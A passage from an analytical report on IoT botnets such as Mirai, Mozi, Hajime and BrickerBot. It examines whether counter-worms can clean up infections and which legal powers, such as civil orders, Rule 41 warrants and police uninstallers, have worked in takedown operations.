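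Surprisingly few infections came back. To count as clean, a device had to stay out of the infection data for another 21 days. In an earlier part of the study, only 5 of 97 customers had another infection in the following five months. Restarting the device can't alone explain this if vulnerable devices catch Mirai again within an hour. Some customers may have changed a password or disconnected the device for good, but most of those who received no notice also stayed clean. Çetin and colleagues considered several explanations and found none satisfactory.

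So the model's assumption of no lasting protection was wrong for most of these customers. Yet the overall number of infections stayed roughly constant during the study, which could happen if other vulnerable devices were coming online about as fast as these customers' devices dropped out.

### Mozi kept spreading without an operator

Later botnets removed some of Mirai's weaknesses. Mozi, which appeared in 2019, reuses Mirai's password-guessing method, but its bots form a peer-to-peer network and pass on the malware themselves. Böck, Sundermann and colleagues (2023) explain in *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* that Mozi also copies itself into a device's startup folders, so it survives a restart. They compared Mozi with Hajime, another peer-to-peer descendant of Mirai, and found that only 0.8 percent of the infected addresses overlapped. The two botnets exploited mostly different flaws,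 perhaps because their operators wanted to avoid competing.

In late 2023, somebody sent Mozi's bots an update that stopped the malware and took its place. The main suspects are Mozi's authors and the Chinese authorities, but it is uncertain who sent it. *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day in 2025, compared with around 17,000 in 2022, although many people had described the update as a complete takedown.

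Nobody seems to be maintaining Mozi. The researchers saw no new versions or instructions during their study, and the newest flaw it exploited dated from 2022. The number of bots stayed fairly stable anyway. At one Pakistani internet provider, infected addresses rose from 4 to 1,014 after early September 2025, possibly because old, unpatched devices had come online.

Mozi is more like Conficker than like the original Mirai, since it can spread without an operator or a server. It could also become useful to criminals again, because many bots still try to report to a web address that is registered but appears to be offline.

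### Four botnets and three million devices

On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets of household devices: Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Investigators seized domains and virtual servers, and police in Canada and Germany acted against suspected operators. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* reports attacks of about 30 terabits per second, almost 50 times the size of the 2016 attack on Krebs.

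The department put the number of infected devices at more than three million, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It's unclear from the quoted statement whether this is the number online at one time or the total over the botnets' lives. Krebs on Security (2026) lists how many attack commands the department attributed to each botnet, including more than 200,000 for Aisuru. These may not all be separate attacks. In the original Mirai study, operators often repeated the same command, so 64,000 commands represented only 15,194 attacks.

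Kimwolf's operators had found a way to reach devices behind home routers, which normally block connections from outside. This greatly increased the number of devices they could infect. The security firm Synthient disclosed the flaw on 2 January 2026, which slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but several other botnets soon copied the method and competed for the same devices. Copying it did not require Kimwolf's code to be published.

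The Justice Department said the March action aimed to prevent further infections and to limit or eliminate the botnets' ability to attack. The seizures did not repair the devices, so rival botnets could still infect them. On 10 April, US prosecutors charged a 23-year-old man from Ottawa with developing and running Kimwolf. Canadian police later arrested him, according to a statement reprinted by Alaska Native News.

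### The proxy network behind cheap TV boxes

In July 2026, the FBI and Google acted against NetNut, a company that sold access to other people's home internet connections. *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the service relied on Popa, a botnet of over two million devices. The software came inside cheap Android TV boxes and unofficial apps. It let paying customers send traffic through the device owner's connection, making the traffic appear to come from an ordinary household.

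In one week in June, Google counted 316 groups of attackers using the NetNut proxy network. It also cited reports that criminals had used NetNut to infect devices with variants of Mirai. Because such a proxy runs inside the home network, it may give attackers access to other devices that the router would otherwise protect.

The authorities seized hundreds of domains, though NetNut's main sales website stayed online at first. Alarum Technologies, an Israeli company that journalists and researchers have linked to NetNut, promised to cooperate fully with law enforcement. Google disabled the accounts the operators used to control devices, and changed Android's built-in malware scanner to warn users and disable apps containing the software.

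Google claims that these actions reduced the number of devices available to NetNut "by millions", which would be nearly all of them if the botnet had just over two million. But Google took part in the operation, and the news report doesn't include device counts from before and after. Disabling the apps should still last longer than seizing servers, because a new server can't use a device that no longer runs the software. It only helps on devices that have Google's scanner, though, and some of the cheapest TV boxes may not.

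## Can a worm be used to clean up another worm?

Because many owners never clean their devices, several people have released counter-worms, which are self-spreading programs that remove or block other malware without the owner's permission. The best-known are Welchia (2003), Wifatch (2014), Hajime (2016) and BrickerBot (2017). BrickerBot often blocked other malware by destroying the device. Some of these programs secured devices for a while, but there is no good evidence that any of them ended another worm.

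### Welchia repaired computers and overloaded networks

The Blaster worm appeared on 11 August 2003 and attacked Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched in July. About a week later, somebody released Welchia, also known as Nachi, which got in through the same flaw. *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* (Bekker, 2003) reports that Welchia deleted Blaster if it found it and tried to download Microsoft's patch. Welchia also used an older flaw in Microsoft's web server software, so it could infect some servers whose owners had already installed the patch against Blaster.

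Welchia caused a lot of trouble of its own. It sent so many test messages in search of new computers that some administrators shut down parts of their networks. UC Davis' *Campus Identifies "Nachi" (aka "Welchia") Internet Worm* warned of this traffic and of computers restarting at random. Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm* adds that the worm "improperly installs" the patch, so even a computer it had patched might need attention.

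Welchia was set to delete itself on 1 January 2004, so its author had apparently planned for its removal. But a later version, Welchia.K, had more ways of getting into computers, according to DShield's *port 135 spikes, Lovegate, Welchia.K, Mailbag, Unix Security*. It is hard to say how much Welchia reduced Blaster, because owners were installing the patch and updating their antivirus programs in the same weeks.

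### How early and how fast must a counter-worm be?

Researchers have modelled contests between harmful and beneficial worms for more than twenty years. *Distributed interaction between computer virus and patch* (2017) cites a 2002 workshop paper that called the beneficial programs "predators". *Encounter-based worms* (2007), which studies devices that infect each other when they meet, treats the contest as a "one-sided interaction", in which the beneficial worm can remove the harmful one but not vice versa.

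A simple version of such a model shows why timing matters so much. Let m be the share of vulnerable machines with the malware, p the share with the counter-worm, and s the share with neither. The malware spreads at rate b and the counter-worm at rate a:

dm/dt = b · s · m − a · p · m

dp/dt = a · p · (s + m)

The counter-worm takes over clean and infected machines alike, so it grows as if the malware didn't exist. Among the machines it hasn't reached yet, the ratio of infected to clean ones is

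m/s = (m₀/s₀) · (p/p₀)^(b/a)

where the zeros mark the values when somebody releases the counter-worm. The ratio rises as the counter-worm spreads because the malware is spreading in the meantime. How steeply it rises depends on b/a, the speed of the malware relative to the counter-worm.

The table shows the largest share of machines that the malware holds at any one time if somebody releases the counter-worm on one machine out of a million.

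| Infected when the counter-worm starts | Counter-worm equally fast | Twice as fast | Five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 82% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 98% | 69% | 8% |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 98% | 86% |

The counter-worm eventually clears every machine in all nine cases, but in most of them the malware infects the majority first. To prevent that, a counter-worm has to start early and spread considerably faster than the malware. Blaster doubled every nine minutes at first. At that rate, one infection would become a million in three hours, after 20 doublings. Welchia came a week later, so it could at best clean up an outbreak that had already happened.

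A worm finds new machines by scanning, so a faster counter-worm usually puts more traffic on the network. This traffic was the main complaint about Welchia.

### What happens when the protection wears off?

The model above assumes that a machine stays protected forever. If a device instead loses its protection whenever it restarts, and devices restart at rate w, the protected share settles at 1 − w/a even without any malware. The same formula describes reinfection with Mirai, with the counter-worm in place of the malware. The counter-worm must therefore keep spreading indefinitely to maintain that share.

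Cleaning up malware with a counter-worm is harder if the malware can lock the counter-worm out, as Mirai did by shutting down remote logins. Suppose each worm blocks the other and a restart removes both. Let b be the malware's infection rate, a the counter-worm's, and w the rate of restarts. Once the malware has spread alone to a steady level, a share w/b of the devices is free at any moment. The counter-worm can grow from there only if it infects devices faster than restarts remove it, so a · w/b must exceed w, which means a > b. The faster worm eventually displaces the slower one, whether it is the malware or the counter-worm. But real devices have different flaws, so two worms can coexist by infecting different devices.

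### Wifatch left a note for the owner

In 2014, a security researcher noticed unfamiliar programs running on his home router. They belonged to Wifatch, which Symantec (2015) later studied for several months. Wifatch got into devices mostly by guessing weak Telnet passwords, then joined a peer-to-peer network to receive updates. It removed several known malware families and shut down Telnet, leaving a message that told the owner to change the password and update the device's software.

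Some devices were harder to defend. Wifatch had a module for one brand of video recorder that could set the machine to restart every week. Symantec guessed that this was meant to clear out malware running in memory. But the later experiments with Mirai showed that a vulnerable device can catch malware again within minutes of a restart.

Symantec estimated the Wifatch network at tens of thousands of devices and saw no harmful use of it. A group calling itself the White Team claimed the work and answered questions about it. Resetting a device removed Wifatch but left the device open to reinfection. Mirai found hundreds of thousands of devices with factory passwords in 2016, so Wifatch, though it came earlier, was evidently too small to do much to reduce the number of vulnerable devices.

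### Hajime closed the ports that Mirai used

After Mirai's code was released, researchers at Rapidity Networks set up fake vulnerable devices to catch a copy. On 5 October 2016, five days after the release, they caught a different worm. In *Hajime*, Edwards and Profetis (2016) described the worm as malicious and named it Hajime, Japanese for "beginning", because Mirai means "future". It tried almost the same passwords as Mirai, but its bots found updates through BitTorrent's public peer-to-peer directory instead of a central server.

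By April 2017 the Hajime worm looked more benign. Symantec's *Hajime worm battles Mirai for control of the Internet of Things* (2017) reports that Hajime blocked four ports, the numbered entry points for network services, including some that Mirai used. About every ten minutes it displayed a signed message whose author called himself "just a white hat", a hacker with good intentions. It contained no attack code except what it needed to spread. However, the author could open a command line on any infected device and add new modules at any time, so the owners had to rely on his word that he meant no harm.

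Herwig, Harvey and colleagues give the best figures for Hajime's size in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*. Each bot had its own cryptographic key, so they could count bots without relying on internet addresses. From late January to late March 2018, they saw about 40,000 bots at a time. Rapidity's 2016 estimate, quoted in SecurityWeek's *White Hat Hacker Created Mysterious IoT Worm, Symantec Says*, was much higher, at 130,000 to 185,000 devices, though Hajime may have shrunk in between.

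Hajime grew sharply whenever its author added a new way to infect devices. In March 2018 he added an attack on MikroTik routers, taken from leaked CIA tools, and the botnet grew from about 43,000 bots to 93,000 within roughly a day. In May he added exploits for two flaws in another type of router, which had been public for only ten days, and the botnet peaked at 95,746 bots 31 hours later. This shows a counter-worm can spread quickly if its author acts soon after a flaw becomes known. It also means Hajime was by then infecting devices that Mirai could never have entered with its password list.

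Hajime's protection lasted only until a device restarted, because the changes that secured the device existed only in memory. In one ten-day period in March 2018, half of the bots disappeared within 5.6 hours. Herwig and colleagues suspected that devices were restarting and being reinfected. But bots in the United States had shorter lifetimes than those in Brazil or India, where home routers probably restart more often, so other causes must have contributed. On 26 March 2018, Hajime's author added a way for it to survive restarts, but only on one type of processor, which accounted for 74 percent of the bots in the study.

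After a device restarted, whichever worm reached it first infected it. If 40,000 Hajime bots and 100,000 Mirai bots had scanned at the same speed, Hajime would have reached about 29 percent of these devices first (40/140). The bot counts come from different years, so this is only an illustration.

Mirai shrank sharply in the months when Hajime was spreading, but action by internet providers explains the decline better than Hajime does. Most of the decline was in a few providers' networks. Hajime picked its targets almost at random across the internet, so I would expect it to have caused a more even decline.

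Hajime, the supposed cure, also apparently generated most of the scanning for the flaw in routers' management system that had caused Mirai's peak. Both worms exploited this flaw. When an attack on it failed, many routers sent a malformed query to the internet's root name servers, where Herwig and colleagues collected a sample. They attributed 96.6 percent of 125 million such queries to Hajime and 3.3 percent to Mirai. The method is indirect, and some of the later queries may have had another cause.

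The Hajime network was still running in 2022 and 2023, when Böck and colleagues scanned it for more than eight months. I know of no confirmed attack that used it, and nobody has established who wrote it or what it was ultimately for.

### BrickerBot destroyed the devices it couldn't secure

BrickerBot's creator, who called himself the Janitor, wrote 84 routines that tried to secure a device, according to Slashdot's *Developer of BrickerBot Malware Claims He Destroyed Over Two Million Devices*, a summary of his interview with Bleeping Computer. When he thought a device was impossible to protect, he turned to a more drastic "Plan B" and wiped its storage. Ars Technica's *BrickerBot, the permanent denial-of-service botnet, is back with a vengeance* (2017) describes what happened when the security company Radware tried this on a Sricam surveillance camera. The camera lost its connection and stopped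 responding after a restart, and a factory reset didn't help.

BrickerBot was not quite a worm in the model's sense, because a destroyed device can't infect others, so the attacks had to come from somewhere else. Radware suspected that the first and third versions used other hacked devices, while the second hid its origin behind the Tor anonymity network.

The Janitor said in April 2017 that he had disabled more than two million devices, and in December that the total had passed ten million, which would be almost 17 times the size of Mirai at its peak. F5, a network security company, recorded a lull in attacks on household devices in 2017. It suggested that BrickerBot or Hajime might be responsible, but it had no data to confirm this or the Janitor's figure of ten million.

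Researchers recorded much smaller numbers. Radware's *"BrickerBot" Results In Permanent Denial-of-Service* reported 1,895 attempts in four days against one of its honeypots, which are decoy devices set up to attract attacks. A later version made 1,295 attempts in 15 hours. These figures count attempts against decoys, so they don't show how many real devices broke. ICS-CERT's *BrickerBot Permanent Denial-of-Service Attack (Update A)* (2017), a US government alert, said that the number of devices carrying out the attacks was unknown.

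Allison Nixon of the security firm Flashpoint doubted that BrickerBot had ever spread widely. In an interview with Krebs (2018), she said that nobody she had asked had seen it in their honeypots. Radware's honeypots had caught it, so she was wrong to suggest that none did, but she may well have been right about its limited spread. An anonymous reader replied that BrickerBot attacked only devices that had first attacked its sensors, so a passive honeypot would miss it. That could reconcile the accounts, but nobody has verified it.

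Nixon also thought the method could make things worse. After the original Mirai botnet lost its server, many devices were still infected but no longer received commands. When BrickerBot restarted such a device without destroying it, the next worm could infect it.

Some of the damage was real. In mid-2017, thousands of customers of BSNL, an Indian internet provider, lost their connections after malware hit their modems. Loeb (2017) links the outage to BrickerBot and cites a newspaper report that the modems were still vulnerable after BSNL reset them, even with new passwords. The Janitor also claimed a part in the Deutsche Telekom outage of November 2016, but Daniel Kaye's badly written version of Mirai already explains that outage.

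### No case met all three conditions

| Counter-worm | Early enough? | Faster than its target? | Lasting protection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welchia | No, a week after Blaster | Unknown | Yes, if the patch installed properly |
| Wifatch | Yes, two years before Mirai | Too few devices to matter | No, a reset removed it |
| Hajime | No, Mirai already had over 200,000 bots | Not in 2016, though later versions grew quickly | Not before March 2018, then on one processor type |
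| BrickerBot | No, by its author's account it started in November 2016, at Mirai's peak | Unknown | Yes, if the device was destroyed |

BrickerBot has a "yes" in the last column, but F5 pointed out that the owner of a ruined camera may buy another that is just as insecure.

### Is it ever justified?

The case for counter-worms depends on the harm from an infection falling on people other than the device's owner. The owner of an infected camera may notice nothing while the websites it attacks go offline. Bruce Schneier, a security expert cited by Ars Technica, argued that neither manufacturers nor customers had a reason to fix the problem. Notifying owners had no measurable effect on Conficker or Mirai. The White Team conceded that Wifatch used other people's equipment, but thought that the bandwidth it saved and the thefts it prevented should outweigh this.

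That is a serious argument, but it leaves out less intrusive options, such as quarantine by internet providers, which worked well against Mirai. Defenders of counter-worms can answer that many providers won't do this, and as far as I can tell they're right.

The most obvious objection is the lack of consent. The White Team agreed that it should have asked first, but pointed out that Wifatch entered only devices with no real protection, which anyone could have entered. However, a counter-worm can't determine from a weak password what a device is for, a worry that had also held back the Torpig researchers. ICS-CERT, which deals with industrial equipment, warned that control systems often contain internet-connected devices that their owners don't know about. Restarting or wiping such a device could do far more harm than the infection the worm prevents. The defence that a device was likely to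 catch something worse anyway is plausible for a camera with a factory password, but much less so for the servers that Welchia entered even though they already had the patch against Blaster.

Mistakes are also hard to correct. Welchia's author had no obvious way to fix its faulty installation of the patch once the worm was out. An update channel makes fixes possible, but whoever controls the channel also controls the devices. When asked whether owners could trust them, the White Team said yes, but that this didn't help, because somebody might steal their key or, more likely, find a bug.

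Hajime had this kind of weakness. In the version that Edwards and Profetis analysed, each file had a field that appeared to be for a signature, but the code didn't check it, so someone else might have been able to use the network to distribute their own programs. Hajime's author later fixed the bugs that the two researchers had reported. This troubled Symantec, because the researchers' report had in effect helped to debug the worm.

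Other people can also reuse the code. The Janitor published BrickerBot's source when he retired, including at least one flaw that was not publicly known, according to Slashdot's *Author of BrickerBot Malware Retires, Says He Bricked 10 Million IoT Devices*. The White Team, by contrast, held back part of Wifatch's code, probably to keep criminals from using it (Schick, 2015). The Janitor also came to worry that he was misleading the public. He told Bleeping Computer that researchers kept warning of dangerous new botnets that then seemed to vanish, so people might stop taking the threat seriously (quoted in SC Magazine's *BrickerBot creators announce retirement from active operations*).

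### Versions with permission

Academic proposals have tried to keep the speed of a counter-worm without its worst features, though good intentions and good design don't amount to the owner's permission. *AntibIoTic* (2017) describes a "white worm" that tries to secure household devices permanently, with a website where experts can follow its progress and report new threats. It rejects BrickerBot's method as illegitimate. *Hey, you, keep away from my device* proposes remotely implanting a program that keeps Mirai out, on the grounds that seizing servers leaves bots for somebody else to reuse.

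Shakkottai's *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* considers computers whose owners have subscribed to a patch service, and finds that a fixed number of servers can't deliver patches nearly fast enough. Suppose a worm doubles every hour among a million machines, and the servers can deliver 10,000 patches an hour. After 20 hours, the servers have delivered 200,000 patches, but the worm has had time to reach almost every unpatched machine. If patched machines pass the patch on to others, however, each one becomes a new source, so the patch can spread exponentially, as a worm does.

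A patch subscription service keeps the useful part of a counter-worm without breaking into anyone's machine. But it protects only people who subscribe, and it can't help devices that have no way to install a patch, such as many of the cameras Mirai infected. Police uninstallers, such as the one used against Emotet, also avoid uncontrolled spreading, because they travel through the botnet's own update channel and reach only machines that are already infected.

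## Which legal powers and forms of cooperation have worked?

The people who released counter-worms did so without permission, but police and companies need a legal basis for a takedown. A civil order can take away domains, a criminal warrant can take servers, and a newer kind of warrant lets police change infected computers. Governments can also seize money, impose sanctions and arrest people. Orders against domains and servers have usually worked quickly, while court-approved cleanup of infected computers has worked on a modest scale. Arrests probably matter most, but many operators live where foreign police can't arrest them.

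### Microsoft sued operators it couldn't name

Microsoft believed Waledac could send over 1.5 billion spam e-mails a day, but it didn't know who ran the botnet. It therefore sued 27 "John Doe" defendants in a federal court in Virginia. On 22 February 2010 a judge ordered 277 domains cut off, as Cranton (2010), a Microsoft lawyer, reports in *Cracking Down on Botnets*.

Defendants normally have a right to hear about a lawsuit before a court acts against them. Microsoft's slide deck *DNS Abuse* lists due process as the legal obstacle to taking down a botnet. A warning would have given the Waledac botnet's operators time to move, so the judge issued the order *ex parte*, without telling them first, though they could contest it afterwards.

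The order worked through the domain registries and cut the bots off from the servers behind the botnet's domains. It couldn't stop the bots from passing instructions to one another, so Microsoft and outside researchers disrupted that peer-to-peer channel by technical means.

Nobody came to court to defend Waledac, so on 27 October the court gave Microsoft the botnet's domains permanently by default judgment. According to Microsoft's *R.I.P. Waledac* (2010), the operators knew about the case, tried to knock the website of Microsoft's law firm offline and threatened a researcher.

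The order left the malware in place. Microsoft counted nearly 64,000 addresses infected with Waledac in the week of 23 July 2010 and just over 58,000 on 30 August. The count fell about 1.8 percent a week, twice Conficker's median rate, though two counts five weeks apart are weak evidence of a trend. Waledac may have declined faster because Conficker was still spreading, whereas Microsoft had seen no new Waledac infections since February.

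Waledac's operator, Pyotr Levashov, went on to build Kelihos, so Microsoft's lawsuit ended the botnet but not his business.

A civil order can also reach a hosting company. In June 2009, in a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission, a US court ordered the internet providers and data centres serving a host named 3FN to cut it off. The FTC alleged that servers at 3FN controlled more than 4,500 malicious programs. A permanent order followed (FTC, 2010). Such an order can disrupt many botnets at once, but only if the court has jurisdiction over the host or its suppliers.

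### Coreflood and the step into private computers

Coreflood recorded what people typed and stole their banking passwords. It had run for almost ten years and infected more than two million computers by April 2011, when US authorities used criminal warrants to seize five command servers and 29 domains.

Seizing the servers would not have been enough because, according to the US Department of Justice, a Coreflood bot that got no response from its server kept recording. The government therefore set up substitute servers and asked a court in Connecticut for permission to respond to the bots, which the court granted in a civil restraining order against 13 unnamed defendants. Whenever an infected computer in the United States requested instructions, the substitute server sent a command to stop the malware temporarily.

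This was new in the United States. The bots made contact first, so the FBI didn't have to break into anything, but its reply changed what a stranger's computer was doing. The court order allowed commands only to US addresses, let owners opt out, and barred officials from looking at stored files.

The order did not allow the FBI to delete Coreflood. A researcher quoted in Dark Reading's *Coreflood Botnet An Attractive Target For Takedown For Many Reasons* said this was a conscious decision, because a bot that deleted itself might crash the computer. According to a York University summary of the case, Chris Palmer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected even to the stop command, because these were other people's computers and nobody knew what would happen to them.

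For deletion, the government asked the owners. FBI agent Briana Neumiller described the procedure to the court (Neumiller (2011), in *Declaration of Briana Neumiller*). The FBI sorted the infected addresses into three groups:

- It gave internet providers a list of their customers' addresses, because only the provider knew who the customers were.
- Local FBI offices contacted organisations that agents could identify from the address, and offered them a form to authorise removal.
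- For foreign addresses, the FBI prepared to notify the police in each country.

By June, agents had sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to computers belonging to 24 victims, none of whom reported problems, according to Krebs on Security (2011). That is almost 800 commands per victim. Written consent evidently works for organisations with many machines, but is a slow way to reach hundreds of thousands of households.

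Coreflood still shrank quickly, by nearly 90 percent in the United States within weeks according to the Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size*, and by more than 95 percent according to a later estimate from an FBI agent (Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI says Coreflood botnet now a mere trickle*). The exact percentages are uncertain because Neumiller's evidence to the court counted requests from bots, not machines. The department credited notification and the fact that Coreflood could no longer update itself to escape antivirus programs. One hospital network found the malware on 2,000 of its 14,000 computers and could repair them without an emergency because Coreflood had already stopped stealing data.

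When the decline levelled off in June, the FBI wanted to switch off the substitute server. Coreflood would then start running again on any machine that still had it, but the stolen data couldn't reach the criminals as long as the government held the domains.

### One warrant for many districts

US police usually need a warrant to search a computer. Until 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure generally let judges issue warrants only for property in their own district. A botnet may have victims in all 94 federal districts, so investigators might have had to apply to 94 courts at the same time, according to the Department of Justice's *Ensuring Botnets Are Not Too Big to Investigate*. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* describes a related problem from 2013, when a judge in Texas refused a warrant for a remote search because the government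 couldn't establish where the computer was.

An amended Rule 41 took effect on 1 December 2016. According to Coppage's *The New Rule 41*, it lets one judge authorise remote searches outside the judge's district if somebody has used technology to hide the computer's location, or if the investigation concerns a botnet that has damaged computers in five or more districts.

Senator Ron Wyden, who led the opposition in Congress, pointed out that a single warrant could cover thousands or millions of computers, most of them belonging to victims (Mother Jones' *The Supreme Court Just Made Government Hacking Much Easier* (2016)). He also warned that a mass operation could go wrong and break an entire hospital system (The Intercept's *Expanded Federal Hacking Authority Goes Into Effect Despite Last-Minute Efforts in Senate* (2016)). The American Civil Liberties Union feared that investigators would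 try one district after another until they found a friendly judge (ABA Journal). Other critics compared the new warrants to "general warrants", which let officers search almost anyone (cited in a Just Security defence of the change).

The Department of Justice's *Additional Considerations Regarding Proposed Amendments to Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure* replies that the change affects only which court hears the application. The Constitution already forbids indiscriminate searches of victims' computers, and a judge must still approve each operation. This is a fair answer to the charge that the change allows general warrants, but it doesn't address Wyden's worry about accidents. Having to apply to dozens of courts made large operations impractical, so removing that requirement makes them more likely even if the constitutional standard stays the same. But the requirement also left victims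 infected, so it wasn't worth keeping for its own sake.

The text in *Proposed Amendment Rule 41* covers searching, seizing and copying data but doesn't mention deleting anything, so a judge who authorises the removal of malware presumably has to treat removal as a kind of seizure.

### Removing PlugX without asking the owners

The PlugX operation shows how far US practice had moved from Coreflood. PlugX is malware that gives an intruder control of a Windows computer. US prosecutors say that China's government paid the hacking group Mustang Panda to develop the version targeted in the operation. Sekoia, a French security company, had found a way to send infected machines a command that deleted the malware, and French police led an international cleanup.

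The Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* describes the US part of the operation. The FBI first tested the deletion commands and concluded that they did not collect files or interfere with legitimate programs. Between August 2024 and 3 January 2025, it obtained nine warrants from one court district in Pennsylvania and removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. It probably needed several warrants because each one expired and switched-off machines kept coming back online.

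US authorities deleted the PlugX malware without first asking the computers' owners. The FBI notified owners through their internet providers, and the authorities delayed public disclosure until January 2025, according to The Record's *DOJ deletes China-linked PlugX malware off more than 4,200 US computers*. Most owners didn't know their computers were infected, so asking each of them would have taken far longer and missed many. But the secrecy gave owners of fragile systems no chance to object. The Justice Department's announcement mentions no damage, though the government is not a neutral judge of its own operation.

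### Who may clean a computer in another country?

The German-led removal of Emotet reached far more computers than the PlugX operation, but its legal basis is disputed. A German order normally gives German officers no power over computers in other countries, such as Canada or Japan.

Police reasonably reply that they did not break into any computers, because the bots contacted servers that the authorities lawfully controlled and downloaded an update. Critics can answer that the owners never agreed to those updates, and that deleting a program changes a computer whichever side made contact. The Coreflood order avoided this dispute by limiting commands to US addresses, which left foreign machines running the malware.

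| Action | Authority | Scope | Safeguards | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waledac, 2010 | Civil order, then default judgment | 277 domains | Operators could contest it later | Court acted before hearing them |
| Coreflood stop command, 2011 | Civil restraining order, then injunction | Infected computers in the US | Opt-out, no access to stored files | Unknown effects on strangers' computers |
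| Coreflood removal, 2011 | Owners' written consent | About 19,000 computers | Consent, prior tests | Too slow for most victims |
| Emotet uninstaller, 2021 | Disputed | About a million computers worldwide | Three months between delivery and removal | Weak claim to act on foreign computers |
| PlugX, 2024–2025 | Nine US warrants | About 4,258 US computers and networks | Prior tests, notice afterwards | Owners had no say beforehand |

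### Who does what in a joint operation

Takedowns need many participants because each has information or powers that the others lack. Security companies often know the malware best. Sekoia found the PlugX deletion command, for example, and Microsoft updated its removal tool to detect Coreflood on the day of that takedown. But companies generally can't legally order a bot to uninstall itself. F-Secure, a Finnish antivirus company, wrote in 2011 that the law treats such a command as "unauthorized use" and that only governments could authorise it.

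Police and prosecutors obtain warrants, while internet providers can match an IP address to a customer. The FBI gave Coreflood data to about 25 of the largest US providers. When servers are abroad, police have to ask their foreign counterparts. Estonia seized several older Coreflood servers within days of a US request under a legal assistance treaty, so formal requests can be fast when both sides are willing.

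Two EU agencies help with this coordination. Europol supports police with analysis, forensics and cryptocurrency tracing. Eurojust supports prosecutors and judges, who have to approve searches in several countries at the same time. During an operation in November 2025, it sent an expert to help with legal requests on the spot, according to Eurojust's *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025).

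The Shadowserver Foundation does much of the work that remains after a takedown is announced, such as notifying providers in the Sality case. *Cracking the Wall of Confinement* (Alowaisheq, Wang and colleagues, 2019) traced 87,974 seized domains to Shadowserver's sinkholes, 131,875 to the FBI's and 103,853 to Microsoft's.

It's unclear what authority the private parties relied on when they cut off Glassworm in May 2026. Google presumably doesn't need a court order to close a calendar account that breaks its terms of service. Terms of service are a less obvious basis for redirecting other people's infected computers to an address controlled by CrowdStrike. This matters because a company enforcing its own contracts can act faster than a court but faces less outside scrutiny.

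### Operation Endgame and repeated action

Operation Endgame, which brings together authorities from about ten countries, is the main attempt to treat takedowns as a continuing campaign. It targets loaders and other malware that gives criminals their first access to a computer, as well as programs that steal passwords. The 2024 figures come from ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting*, and those for the later rounds come from Eurojust.

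| Date | Main targets | Servers | Domains | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, SystemBC, Pikabot, SmokeLoader, Bumblebee | Over 100 | Over 2,000 | Arrests of SmokeLoader customers followed in 2025 |
| May 2025 | Bumblebee, Latrodectus, Qakbot, DanaBot, HijackLoader, TrickBot, WarmCookie | Over 300 | 650 | 20 arrest warrants |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT and a botnet | 1,025 | 20 | Main VenomRAT suspect arrested in Greece |
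| June 2026 | SocGholish, StealC, Amadey | 326 | 142 | None announced |

Bumblebee was a target in both of the first two rounds, so the May 2024 action had not eliminated it. Qakbot and TrickBot had also survived earlier takedowns, and DanaBot was active again by November 2025. Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025) says the second round partly targeted successors to malware from the first.

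Repeated takedowns can still work if criminals need more resources to recover than police need to strike again. If a botnet needs six months to recover and police hit it once a year, it would be out of action half the time, even though no single takedown ended it. Operation Endgame hasn't properly tested this, because most of its rounds targeted different malware.

The campaign's clearest advantage was that police could use evidence from one round in the next. SmokeLoader's operator, who called himself "Superstar", charged customers to install their software on infected computers. Police seized his customer database in 2024, matched the usernames to real people, and questioned or arrested several of them the following year. Some cooperated and let investigators examine their devices. A loader business needs customers, and police may be able to reach them even when the operator lives somewhere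 they can't.

By May 2025 the police had also seized cryptocurrency worth €21.2 million in total through Endgame. Sanctions can add to this financial pressure by forbidding people in the sanctioning country to do business with a named person. They make the profits harder to spend and a ransom riskier to pay, though they don't stop anyone from writing malware.

It is hard to tell how much Endgame has reduced infections. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) reports that authorities recovered 27 million compromised data sets in June 2026, which helps victims secure their accounts, but it gives no count of infected machines before and after.

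### Seized domains don't stay seized

A court order against a domain does little good if the domain goes back on sale while bots are still looking for it. Alowaisheq and colleagues studied this using domain registration histories and six years of records of where domains had pointed, and identified 625,692 seized domains. Defenders had taken almost two thirds of the sinkholed domains before criminals used them, mostly because a domain generation algorithm would have produced those names later.

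About 56 percent of all the seized domains had become available to buy again, including 14 percent of those seized within the previous ten months. Domains seized by registrars, the companies that sell names to the public, stayed in a sinkhole for about a year on average, while Microsoft kept its domains there for about three years. If a botnet declines at Conficker's median rate, about 63 percent of its bots remain after one year and about 25 percent after three.

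However, the release figure overstates the danger. Domain generation algorithms produced more than half of the released domains, and bots often look for such a domain for only a day or a week. Confirmed cases of criminals getting a domain back are also rare. The researchers found 133 domains that one defender had seized and a different one seized again after a period of activity. Old copies of the websites survived for 28 of these, and two of those showed clear abuse. One sold illegal medicines and the other belonged to a hacker group, and neither is known to have controlled a botnet. This method would miss any domain that nobody seized a second time.

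Mistakes by defenders were a more serious finding. A name server tells computers where a domain leads, so whoever controls it can redirect every domain that depends on it. The Conficker Working Group let the addresses of three of its name servers expire in February 2011, and strangers bought them. When one address was sold that May, 88,392 Conficker domains still pointed to its server. In July 2018, 29,677 domains still depended on the three servers. The researchers were also able to take over a domain that the FBI had seized from a card-fraud forum, because it still pointed to a cloud service where the FBI's account had lapsed.

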